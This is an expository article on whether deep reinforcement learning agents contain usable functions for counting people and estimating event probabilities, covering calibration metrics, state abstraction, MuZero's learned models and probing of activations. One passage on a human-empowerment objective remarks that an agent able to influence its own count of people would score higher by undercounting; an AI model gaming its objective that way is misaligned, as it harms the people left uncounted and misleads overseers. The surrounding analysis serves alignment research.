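# Counting people and estimating event probabilities in deep reinforcement learning agents

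## The two functions wanted and the parts of a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks of many layers, and engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, steer robots and work through long reasoning problems. Training produces a network that chooses actions. If the network controls a machine among people, it may keep the machine away from them and avoid risky moves, but it need not contain any part that another program could call to get the number of people nearby or the probability of an accident.

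One function returns the number of people in a specified region at a specified time. A separate function returns the probability that a specified event happens within a specified period, given the current state, the next action and the policy the agent follows afterwards. Training rewards only the agent's actions, so an engineer who wants either number has to find it inside the agent or supply it from outside.

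### A delivery robot and its parts

Suppose a hospital uses a small wheeled robot to carry parcels along a corridor where staff, patients and visitors walk. Twice a second, the robot's computer receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and some distance readings, and sends the motors an action, such as go forward, slow down, turn aside or stop. The robot's action and people's movements change the corridor, and the next observation arrives. During training, each new observation comes with a reward, a number the designers chose to measure how well the job is going. For example, they might give +10 for a delivery, −0.1 for each time step and −50 for touching a person.

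*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 20 steps away is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. The penalties for the 20 steps add up to about 1.8, so the discounted total (the "return") is about 6.4. A value function is trained to predict this return from a given state. The Q function also takes an action as input. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

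The policy is the trained function that maps what the agent observes to an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, allows it to be anything from a lookup table to a procedure that runs a search before each move. In deep reinforcement learning, it is normally a neural network. Its output is often a set of probabilities, such as 0.7 for going forward and 0.3 for slowing down. These are the probabilities that the robot will choose each action, not that any event will happen in the corridor.

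A world model is anything that predicts what happens next, given the present state and an action. An engineer can write one by hand from the laws of motion or train one as a separate network. Zhu observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that researchers use the term loosely, for both video generators and learned simulators, and some regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. An engineer can estimate the probability of a collision by running a separate world model forward a thousand times and counting the collisions, if collisions are recognisable in its output. This method doesn't work when the world model exists only implicitly in the policy, because there is no separate model to run.

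*Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists the environment model as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system. A model-based agent learns how states follow from actions and uses that model to plan or to improve its policy. A model-free agent learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. Murphy points out that model-free training can take a very large number of interactions. This is expensive on a real robot, but the designers don't have to model a corridor full of people.

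The camera does not show the whole corridor. A nurse may be standing behind an open door, and the robot would receive the same image whether she was there or not. The standard way to handle this partial observability is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done so far. With an exact belief state, adding up the probabilities of all the world states that have two people in the region would give the probability that there are two. But Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", so designers use less demanding methods, such as feeding the network the last few images or using a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers forward from one step to the next.

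That vector is a latent state, a set of numbers that summarises the network's situation. Its several hundred numbers are unlabelled. One may rise when a person approaches, or information about the person may be spread across many of them or missing altogether. According to Murphy, recurrent policies often work well in partly hidden environments, though they do not explicitly represent a belief state or uncertainty.

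### Who wants the numbers, and why

Much of the demand comes from people who want to write such numbers into an agent's goal. Aspiration-based designs, for example, give an agent a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. The target could be an expected value for some quantity, or a set of acceptable probability distributions over final outcomes. A household robot sent to buy apples could have the task of ending with 26 apples on average, while keeping the 5 per cent quantile of the number of people alive afterwards to at least 8 billion.

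The condition on survivors requires that the chance of fewer than 8 billion people surviving not exceed 5 per cent. As written, it would allow a plan with a 4 per cent chance that nobody survives. A program that checks the condition needs both functions, because it needs a person count and a probability for every possible final state. The designs take both functions from a world model, and the proof that the basic algorithm meets its target assumes that this model predicts correctly.

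*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot whose reward depends only on the power of the humans around it, not on finishing tasks. A person's power is roughly the number of goals they could reach. For each human and each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that the human would attain the goal by pursuing it. To calculate a person's power, the formula raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, which favours reliable options over gambles, adds up the results over all goals and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals then has log₂ k bits of power.

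The power calculated for a population depends heavily on who is counted. The later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), combines the individual powers I as P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum has one term for each human and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people are in the corridor. A patient whose wheelchair the robot has boxed in has only one possible outcome, so her power is 0 bits, while a nurse who can reach any of four rooms has 2 bits. The sum is 1 + 0.25, and P is about −0.3. Omitting the patient from the set of humans lowers the sum to 0.25 and raises P to 2.

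Each human adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the score. Leaving anyone out therefore raises the score, and leaving out the person with the least power raises it most. An agent that could influence its own count of people would score higher by undercounting.

Both papers assume that the set of humans and the world model are given. The 2025 experiment took place in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan of square cells, with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the human wanted to go. This result is evidence about the objective but not about counting, because the experimenters had placed exactly one human in the grid. The 2026 paper treats training the world model as outside its scope, and Heitzig and Potham expect the question of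 who counts as human to cause problems in very large settings.

An earlier set of experiments is small enough to trace exactly where the number of people came from. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards a single bystander. They trained agents to balance moral theories, each with its own reward. The utilitarian reward was minus the number of people harmed, so it was −X if the trolley hit the group of X people and −1 if the agent diverted it. A rule-based theory, which penalizes only harm that the agent causes, gave 0 for letting the trolley run and −1 for diverting it.

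According to the appendix, the network's input contained a label for the object on each tile and a separate entry for the value of X, so the agents did not have to work out X. During training the simulator drew X from a continuous range between 1 and 10, so an agent might face 6.5 people on the track. The agents also had no risk to estimate, because the rules of the grid determined where the trolley went once the agent had acted. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that rewarding ethical behaviour in a complex simulation or in the real world requires classifiers that recognise events such as bodily harm.

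### Defining the person count

To define "the number of people in the corridor", the designers must decide who counts, which region to cover and what time the count refers to. A patient asleep on a stretcher and a baby in a sling presumably count, but a face on a poster does not. The region might be the 12 metres between the robot and the next set of double doors, and the designers must also decide how to treat someone standing on its boundary. Counting the people there now is a perception task, whereas the count when the robot reaches the doors is a forecast and depends on what the robot does in between.

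Counting the visible people is a different function from counting all the people present, and a system can do the first perfectly while being dangerously wrong about the second. An object detector, a network that marks people in an image, returns only the visible count, which leaves out the nurse behind the door. The count of people present includes her, but because the sensors cannot detect her, a function can at best return a probability that she is there.

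Suppose the corridor has three places, each with room for one person, and their chances of being occupied are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The expected count is the sum, 1.6. If the three places are independent, the chance that all of them are empty is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036, so the chance of at least one person is 0.964. A program that counts every place with a chance above 0.5 returns 2. These are correct answers to three different questions. The most complete output is the whole distribution: 0.036 for nobody, 0.382 for one person, 0.528 for two and 0.054 for three.

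Which of these to use depends on the purpose. A rule that the robot must crawl whenever anybody may be present requires the chance of at least one person. An estimate of how many people a spill would affect requires the expected count. The thresholded count is the easiest to read but the riskiest to rely on. If ten places each have a 0.3 probability of containing a person, it returns 0, although the expected count is 3 and the chance of at least one person is 97 per cent if the places are independent.

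If the places are not independent, the chance of an empty corridor may be lower or higher than the 0.036 calculated by assuming independence. The 0.9 and the 0.1 might refer to the same porter, who is certainly in one of two doorways, so the corridor is never empty. Or the three people might arrive as a group, so that the less likely places fill only when the 0.9 place is full, and the chance of an empty corridor is then 0.1. The expected count is 1.6 in every case, but dependence can affect a condition on a quantile, like the one in the apple-buying task. The 5 per cent quantile of the count is 1 for independent places and 0 for the group.

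### Defining the event probability

The function P(E within H steps | s, a, then π) is the probability that event E happens within the next H steps, given that the agent is in state s, takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. This probability is well defined only if E, H, s, a and π are all specified.

The event must be defined so that a person or a program can check a recording for it, which is possible for "touches a person" but not for "behaves dangerously". The horizon H can also change the probability greatly. If the risk of contact is one in a thousand at every step, the probability of contact is 1 per cent over 10 steps (five seconds of driving) and 63 per cent over 1,000 steps (a little more than eight minutes).

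The probability of contact depends on both the robot's current action and the policy it follows afterwards. Suppose that going forward in the corridor carries a 0.02 chance of contact in the next step, and that the policy then slows the robot down, which reduces the following step's risk to 0.01. The chance of contact within two steps is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3.0 per cent. If the policy keeps up the robot's speed instead, the second step is as risky as the first and the total is about 4.0 per cent. If the robot stops now, at a risk of 0.001, and then moves off slowly, at a risk of 0.01, the total is about 1.1 per cent. An event probability measured under one policy may therefore no longer hold after engineers retrain the robot.

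The policy π covers only the robot. Human behaviour is part of the environment, so a probability estimated in a simulator where pedestrians always step aside will be too low for a ward where some people cannot. Heitzig and Potham address this by making the probability depend on a model of human behaviour that includes people's habits and mistakes.

The state needs the same care, because the robot rarely observes all of it. In practice the function takes the history of observations, or a latent state that summarises them, and averages over what is hidden. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the nurse is behind the door, and driving past carries a 5 per cent risk of contact if she is there and 0.1 per cent if she is not. The event probability is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 3 per cent. In this example, an error in counting people directly makes the event probability wrong.

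The calculation over two steps extends to any horizon. The probability of E within k steps, pₖ(s, a), equals the probability that E happens in the next step, plus the sum of pₖ₋₁ over the next states in which E has not happened, weighted by their probabilities, with the next action chosen by π. This recursion has the same form as the one for the Q function. If the reward is 1 when E first occurs and 0 otherwise, the episode ends at E or after H steps, and there is no discounting, then Q(s, a) is exactly the probability of E within H steps. Reinforcement learning methods can therefore estimate event probabilities, but an ordinary agent's Q function is trained on a different reward.

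The discount must be removed because it changes what the number means. At γ = 0.99, by Murphy's arithmetic, a reward of 1 that is certain to arrive in 15 steps has a value of 0.86. Read as a probability, that would imply a 14 per cent chance that a certain event will not happen. If the discount is treated as a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step, the value is the probability that E happens before a random cut-off, but safety rules are seldom about that probability. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham described their goal values as simply the probability of the event, although their experiment used a discount of 0.99. In the 2026 paper they more accurately call it a discounted probability.

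### Calibration and how to score it

No single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.2 was wrong, but one can compare many forecasts with what happened. A function is calibrated if the event follows on 20 per cent of the occasions when the function returns 0.2, and likewise for every other value. The formal condition in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) is E[Y | Z] = Z, where Z is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

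Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It groups similar forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The Brier score uses no bins and is the mean of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, (Z − Y)². Lower is better for both.

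Suppose the robot makes ten forecasts of "emergency braking within 20 steps". It forecasts 0.2 five times, and braking follows once. It forecasts 0.8 five times, and braking follows three times. The low forecasts match the observed frequency of 0.2, while the high ones exceed the observed frequency of 0.6 by 0.2. The ECE is therefore half of 0 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.1. For the Brier score, the low group contributes 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 and the high group contributes 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40. The score is the sum of these divided by ten, which is 0.22.

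Two other functions serve as comparisons. One always returns 0.4, the overall frequency, and the other keeps the robot's two groups but returns 0.6 instead of 0.8. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The table gives both. Refinement here reflects how well the forecasts separate risky occasions from safe ones.

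| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 five times, 0.8 five times | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 ten times | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 five times, 0.6 five times | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The constant forecast is perfect by ECE but worthless to the robot, which would get the same number in an empty corridor as in a crowded one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among the measure's known weaknesses. The Brier score ranks the constant forecast last. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. However, it usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, so a score of 0.20 means little without another forecaster's score for comparison. Someone judging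 a supplied function should ask for its ECE and Brier score, along with the Brier score of the constant forecast.

Ten forecasts are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. If the robot's 0.8 were exactly right, three or fewer brakings in five occasions would still occur about 26 per cent of the time, so the gap in the example may be due to chance. Such gaps are common in bins with few forecasts. The measured ECE of the same function also tends to fall as the test set grows, so comparing values from test sets of different sizes can be misleading.

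Bins can hide errors too. Suppose a function returns 0.01 on half of the occasions and 0.09 on the other half, while the true rate is always 0.05. With ten equal bins, every forecast falls into the lowest bin, where the average forecast equals the frequency, so the ECE is zero although every forecast is wrong. Nearly all collision forecasts would fall into that bin, so rare events need much narrower bins at the bottom of the scale.

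Many papers also use the name ECE for a different calculation. The version that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) introduces compares the classifier's confidence in its preferred answer with how often that answer is correct. A forecast of 0.1 for a collision then becomes a confidence of 0.9 in "no collision" and shares a bin with forecasts of 0.9 for a collision. If there are equally many of each, and collisions follow 20 per cent of the low forecasts and all of the high ones, the errors cancel and the ECE is again zero. An event probability should instead be compared with how often the event itself occurs.

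The Brier score is also less informative when events are rare. If contact with a person occurs in one case in a thousand, a function that always returns 0 scores 0.001, which looks excellent. A function that always returns the correct average rate scores only a millionth better.

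## Why training does not produce these functions

Training a deep reinforcement learning agent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from targets computed from experience. Designers can expect a reliable output for "people in the corridor" or "chance of contact" only if the loss includes a term for it. The usual losses have no such term, although training can still leave much of the relevant information inside the network.

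### The loss contains rewards but not people

Suppose the delivery robot learns a Q function. After each step, the training program compares the prediction Q(s, a) with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The loss is the squared difference. If the network predicted 6 and the robot then bumped into a nurse, ending the run, the target is −50 and the loss is 56², or 3,136. The program then changes the weights to lower the prediction. Neither "nurse" nor "contact" appears in this calculation, and a penalty of 50 for hitting a glass door would have given the same loss.

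Part of the training code must recognise people in order to apply the −50 penalty when the robot touches one. But that code is outside the network, and only the number it produces enters the loss. In a simulator, it can read every simulated person's position directly, which no program can do in a real corridor. It also detects only contact, so it provides no information about the people the robot avoids.

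Training also does not determine where the network stores a piece of information. If an engineer swapped two entries of the latent state, along with the weights that connect them to the rest of the network, the outputs and the loss would stay the same. A network that stored the count in entry 17 would score no better than one that stored it in entry 240 or spread it over fifty entries. The designers have to add a term to the loss and supply labelled examples to get an output with a known location and meaning.

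### A value mixes chance with worth

A value function forecasts the future, but a value alone does not give the probability of a particular event, because it is an average of what the possible outcomes are worth, weighted by their probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 both contribute −1. With no discount, the robot's value could be 1 lower than usual because of a 2 per cent chance of touching a person, a 10 per cent chance of failing to deliver the parcel or a guaranteed delay of ten steps.

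An engineer who knows the rewards can use the value to calculate an upper limit on the probability of contact. Suppose a run ends on delivery or at the first contact, and returns at most −50 with contact and at most 10 without. If the probability of contact is p, the value V cannot exceed 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p, so p is at most (10 − V)/60. For a value of 8, the limit is 3.3 per cent, but the true probability may be zero, because a contact-free delivery that takes 20 steps also has a value of exactly 8. That range is far too wide for a hospital that tolerates one contact in a thousand runs. A risk of that size lowers the value by about 0.05, half as much as one step's delay, and the network's ordinary prediction errors could easily hide it.

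An undiscounted Q function with contact as its only reward would give the probability of contact. But a robot trained only on the penalty for contact would learn to park out of the way and deliver nothing, so designers add other rewards to get useful behaviour. The Q function then combines all the rewards into one value, and the probability of contact can't be read from it.

### A policy can leave out the count

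The network may also treat a corridor with one person and a corridor with three as the same situation. The theory of state abstraction describes when it can do this without acting any worse. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each environment state to an abstract state, usually mapping many states to the same one. Anything that takes only the abstract state as input must produce the same output for all the states that share it.

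*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five types of abstraction by what two states must have in common to be merged. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards.) The types run from strict to loose, and an abstraction that meets one type's condition also meets those of all the looser types.

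Suppose a porter blocks the corridor in one state, and the porter and two visitors block it in another. The robot can wait or drive on. Waiting gives a reward of −0.1, after which the corridor is clear and the rest of the run has a value of 6, so the value of waiting is 5.9. Driving on touches everyone in the way and ends the run, with a reward of −50 for the contact and −0.1 for the step.

With a single penalty for any contact, driving on is worth −50.1 in both states. With a penalty of 50 for each person touched, it is worth −50.1 with one person and −150.1 with three. The third version keeps the per-person penalty, but the group of three takes three steps to leave. This lowers the value of waiting to 5.7 in that state only. The table shows which types of abstraction allow the two states to merge.

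| Type | What the two states must share | Single penalty | Penalty per person | Per person, slow to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Reward and chances of reaching each abstract state, for every action | yes | no | no |
| φ_Qπ | Value of every action, under every policy | yes | no | no |
| φ_Q* | Value of every action, under the best policy | yes | no | no |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | yes | yes | no |
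| φ_π* | The best action | yes | yes | yes |

The robot's designers chose the single penalty, under which even the strictest of the five types allows the network to discard the difference between one person and three. If it does, no later analysis of its latent state can recover the count.

The four stricter types always preserve the best policy. The loosest, φ_π*, sometimes does not, because it can merge states with different values, and a planner using the merged state may then wrongly head for it or avoid it. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman illustrated the types with a small grid in which the state consisted of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent could raise the counter for a fixed penalty or raise the colour for a penalty that depended on the present colour. The φ_Q* abstraction kept X, Y and the colour, φ_a* kept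 X and Y, and φ_π* kept only X. All three dropped the counter, which had no effect on any reward. The colour affected only the penalty for an action that was never worth taking, much as the number of people in the robot's way affects only the penalty for driving into them.

Training can likewise produce a policy that does not estimate event probabilities. If driving on has probability p of contact and is worth 6 without contact, its value is about 6 − 56p, compared with 5.9 for waiting. Driving on is better only if p is below about 0.18 per cent. The policy has to distinguish risks above that threshold from risks below it, but it can treat a 1 per cent risk and a 90 per cent risk alike, since the robot should wait in both cases. For agents that pursue only immediate goals, a theorem shows that their choices need not reveal any of the environment's transition probabilities.

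This theory applies to neural networks if, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests, one treats the network's latent features as the abstract state and its remaining layers as the value function. The theory shows what a network can discard without performing worse, but a given network may discard less. A typical loss has no term that penalises the network for keeping track of all three people in the camera image.

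### MuZero's three targets

A world model may not provide either function, even when it is a separate network and works very well for its purpose. It looks like a better source for both because a program could run it forward and count people or collisions in the results, but MuZero shows why this can fail. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, which was built at the AI company DeepMind. Without knowledge of the rules, MuZero matched the superhuman play of the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games.

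MuZero has three connected parts. A representation function turns the observations so far into a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. To choose a move, the program searches through possible sequences of actions using only these predictions. For training, it replays a recorded stretch of experience through the model for K further steps (K was 5) and minimises

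L = Σₖ [ℓ(uₖ, ûₖ) + ℓ(zₖ, ẑₖ) + ℓ(πₖ, π̂ₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

The hats mark the model's predictions, and ℓ stands for an error measure suited to each quantity. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the sum of the rewards that followed and, in Atari games, a search-based estimate of what came after them. The policy target π is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". The loss does not require the latent state to match the game's real state or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

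The theory behind this approach is value equivalence. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) call a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment. They proved that if a model meets this condition for all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on how far the model departs from value equivalence.

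They also proved that if part of the state has no effect on value, the model can give that part any behaviour. Suppose there is a waiting room behind a glass wall in the corridor, and nobody in it ever gets in the robot's way. A value-equivalent model could have the waiting room always empty, or full of people who appear and vanish, and the robot's plans would be just as good, so a count of the people in the waiting room from such a model would be worthless.

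Such a model need not contain probabilities either. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can correctly predict the expected value of the next state even when the environment is random. Suppose a nurse has a 20 per cent chance of stepping out of a doorway, and the next state is worth −10 if she does and 5 if she doesn't. The expected value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. A deterministic model can predict a single latent state with a value of 2, although neither outcome has that value. Running the model repeatedly from the same state with the same actions would give the same prediction every time, so an engineer could not recover the 20 per cent this way.

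A model that draws random outcomes can have a higher loss than one that always predicts the average. When the loss compares a random outcome from the model with one from the environment, the expected squared error includes the variance of both. In the nurse example, each variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 15², or 36. A model with exactly the right probabilities therefore has an expected loss of 72, while a model that always predicts a value of 2 has an expected loss of 36. Voelcker and colleagues found that losses of this kind favour models with too little randomness, and they proposed subtracting an estimate of the model's variance. This correction removes the penalty for randomness, but any probabilities that give an expected value of 2 still minimise the corrected loss. They call the corrected loss "calibrated" only in that sense, and it does not make the model's event probabilities match observed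 frequencies.

### Testing MuZero on policies it had not followed

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how closely MuZero achieves value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then applied the same sequence of actions to the real environment and the learned model, and compared the discounted sums of rewards.

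For each agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which the model was trained. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models saved early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less clear in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

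Researchers tested whether planning could make up for this by removing MuZero's learned policy, which normally steers the search towards familiar actions, and estimating values by random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than search with the real rules. MuZero plays well partly because its policy keeps the search where the model is accurate.

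A well-trained robot rarely drives at people, so action sequences that end in contact are probably among those its model predicts least accurately. Estimating the chance of contact under a different policy, such as maintaining speed near a doorway, has the same problem. He and colleagues tested only deterministic environments and measured errors in reward, so their results do not show how large the errors in an event probability would be. They also caution that their conclusions may not apply to models trained with additional losses.

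### Models that predict images or latent states

One additional loss trains the model to predict observations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an observation, on two board games and three Atari games. The agents played about as well overall as agents without a decoder. On positions like those from late in training, the decoder reproduced the stones in Go and Gomoku accurately. In the Atari games it usually got the outlines right, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman.

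Counting stones in a decoded Go position is easy. The observation has separate grids of zeros and ones for each player's stones, and the designers chose these grids and know what each one stands for, so a program only has to add up the right grid. A decoded Atari screen is a 96 × 96 image with three colour values at each point, and none of these values identifies a ghost. An engineer would need an object detector to count ghosts on the screen or people in a predicted image of a corridor.

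The missing ball also shows that a decoded image is an unreliable guide to what the agent has retained. The Breakout agent with the decoder averaged about 359 points, compared with 383 for the agent without it, and could hardly have scored that well without some information about the ball. The decoder probably omits the ball because it covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the error. A person at the far end of a corridor also covers few pixels, so a decoder might omit them too.

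Predictions also became less accurate further into the future. In the Atari games, they stayed close to actual play for about five steps, the length used in training, and then drifted away. For the delivery robot, five steps would be two and a half seconds.

Other models predict only the next latent state, so planning takes less computation but an object detector has no image to work on. An engineer would need a function that detects people directly from the latent state, and a function that works on latent states computed from real observations may fail on predicted ones. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of latent state over one successful run of a simple driving task. The states computed from the observations and those predicted from the starting point diverged into different regions because MuZero's loss has no term that keeps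 them together, and the paper proposed adding one.

### Finding a concept inside a model

Even when an AI's model of the world is very accurate, the programmer still has to find the right concept in it. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, but a program that applies this definition has to locate carbon atoms and bonds in the AI's model.

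The article starts from an idealised agent with enormous computing power, which considers every program up to a certain length and running time that could predict its sensor readings. Suppose one of these programs predicts the agent's webcam signal perfectly. The programmers understand the program's output, because it has to match that signal. The program may also contain a detailed map of every atom in the room, but the programmers don't know the map's format, and there is no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from an arbitrary successful predictor.

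If the AI's model happened to store each atom as a type number followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with, a few lines of code could count the atoms of type 6 that have four neighbours of type 6. The code would break if the AI found a more efficient way to represent diamonds or adopted a physics in which atoms were no longer basic. According to Arbital, changes of representation will probably cause trouble long before new physics does. Retraining the delivery robot could likewise break a person count that depends on particular entries in its latent state.

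"Person" is harder to define than "diamond" because its boundary is partly a moral question. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee, which has some of a typical person's mental abilities but lacks others. Knowing every fact about its brain would not settle whether to count it as a person. Any function that counts people includes a decision about such cases, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

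A commenter on the article objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the concept into the model by hand, which nobody would do with a complicated one. An AI could instead learn from experience what "programmer" refers to, and update the concept through the same learning process when the model changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, and training a function on labelled examples is a practical way to act on it. But somebody still has to supply the labels and check, after every change to the model, that the function is picking out people and not things that only look like them on camera, such as faces on posters.

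### What training tends to keep

A trained agent can still have information about people, even if all these arguments are correct. If the designers subtract 50 from the reward for each person the agent touches, the value of driving on depends on whether one person or three are in the way, and a network that represented both states identically could not predict both values correctly. If they subtract 50 for touching a person and 1 for bumping into an abandoned trolley, the network has to distinguish people from trolleys whenever either may be in the way. The more ways people affect the rewards, the less of this information the network can discard without making worse predictions.

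de Vries and colleagues found an example of this in the driving task, MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car's position and speed fully describe the state. MuZero's loss did not require the latent state to represent either of them, yet the four-number latent state reproduced the layout of the true states to a large extent, with some regions stretched or compressed. It also grouped states with similar values together. This is encouraging but not surprising, because a network can hardly predict rewards in MountainCar without both quantities. The number of people in a corridor is seldom so essential. Probing experiments have found unlabelled information about objects in more complex agents too.

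The network retains the information that helped it predict rewards or choose actions, which may not be the information an engineer wants. Under the single penalty, training encourages the network to represent whether a person is in the robot's way, but not how many people there are. Its latent state might therefore support an excellent function for "path blocked by a person" but a useless one for the person count. It is worth checking whether the count affects any action's value before searching the network for it.

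## Reading people and objects from the agent's activations

If people affect the rewards, a trained agent's latent state probably contains some information about them. An engineer can look for it with a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a fact from the agent's activations (the numbers its network computes between observation and action). Researchers have recovered positions, future routes and numbers of objects with probes. It is harder to show that the information came from the agent and to turn facts about single objects into a count of people.

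### How to fit and check a probe

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the delivery robot's latent state encodes whether someone is within two metres. They run the trained robot in a simulator and save the latent state at every step. The simulator stores everyone's position, so a short script can label each saved state "yes" or "no". The engineers then fit the probe to these labelled states without changing the robot's network.

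A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g + bₖ

Here g is the vector of activations, and the probe learns the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ from the labelled examples. The formula pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ) turns the scores lₖ into probabilities. For example, g might have only two entries, 0.5 and 2.0. If the weights for "yes" are 1.0 and 0.8 and the constant is −1.1, the score for "yes" is 0.5 + 1.6 − 1.1 = 1.0. With a score of 0 for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.73. To predict a quantity such as a distance, the probe returns the score itself.

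The engineers should test the probe on runs that were not used to train it. Neighbouring steps in a run are almost identical, so a random split of the steps would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set.

High accuracy is still weak evidence without controls. One control is a probe on the raw observation. If it does equally well, the agent's network has contributed nothing, and the engineers could train a detector on the camera image instead. Another control is a probe on a network with the same design but random weights. Random weights can also mix the inputs in a way that makes a fact easier to read, so only an improvement over this control is due to training.

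The agent may also never use the information that a probe finds. To test this, the engineers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. If they add the "yes" weights to the latent state in an empty corridor, the robot should slow down as if someone were there. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have that effect.

### Future routes in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied this method to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no separate world model. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and updates them three times before each move. After 250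 million training steps, it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction had five possible labels, the four directions and "never". Earlier studies of game-playing programs, such as McGrath and colleagues' search for chess concepts in AlphaZero, usually treated a concept as a function of the position alone. The Sokoban labels also depend on what the agent does afterwards, as an event probability does, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after the episode had ended.

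A 1 × 1 probe received the 32 numbers for one square and had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A 3 × 3 probe also received the numbers for the surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. The training data came from 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 steps, and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores. For the label "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right, recall is the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows the average F1 score across the five labels.

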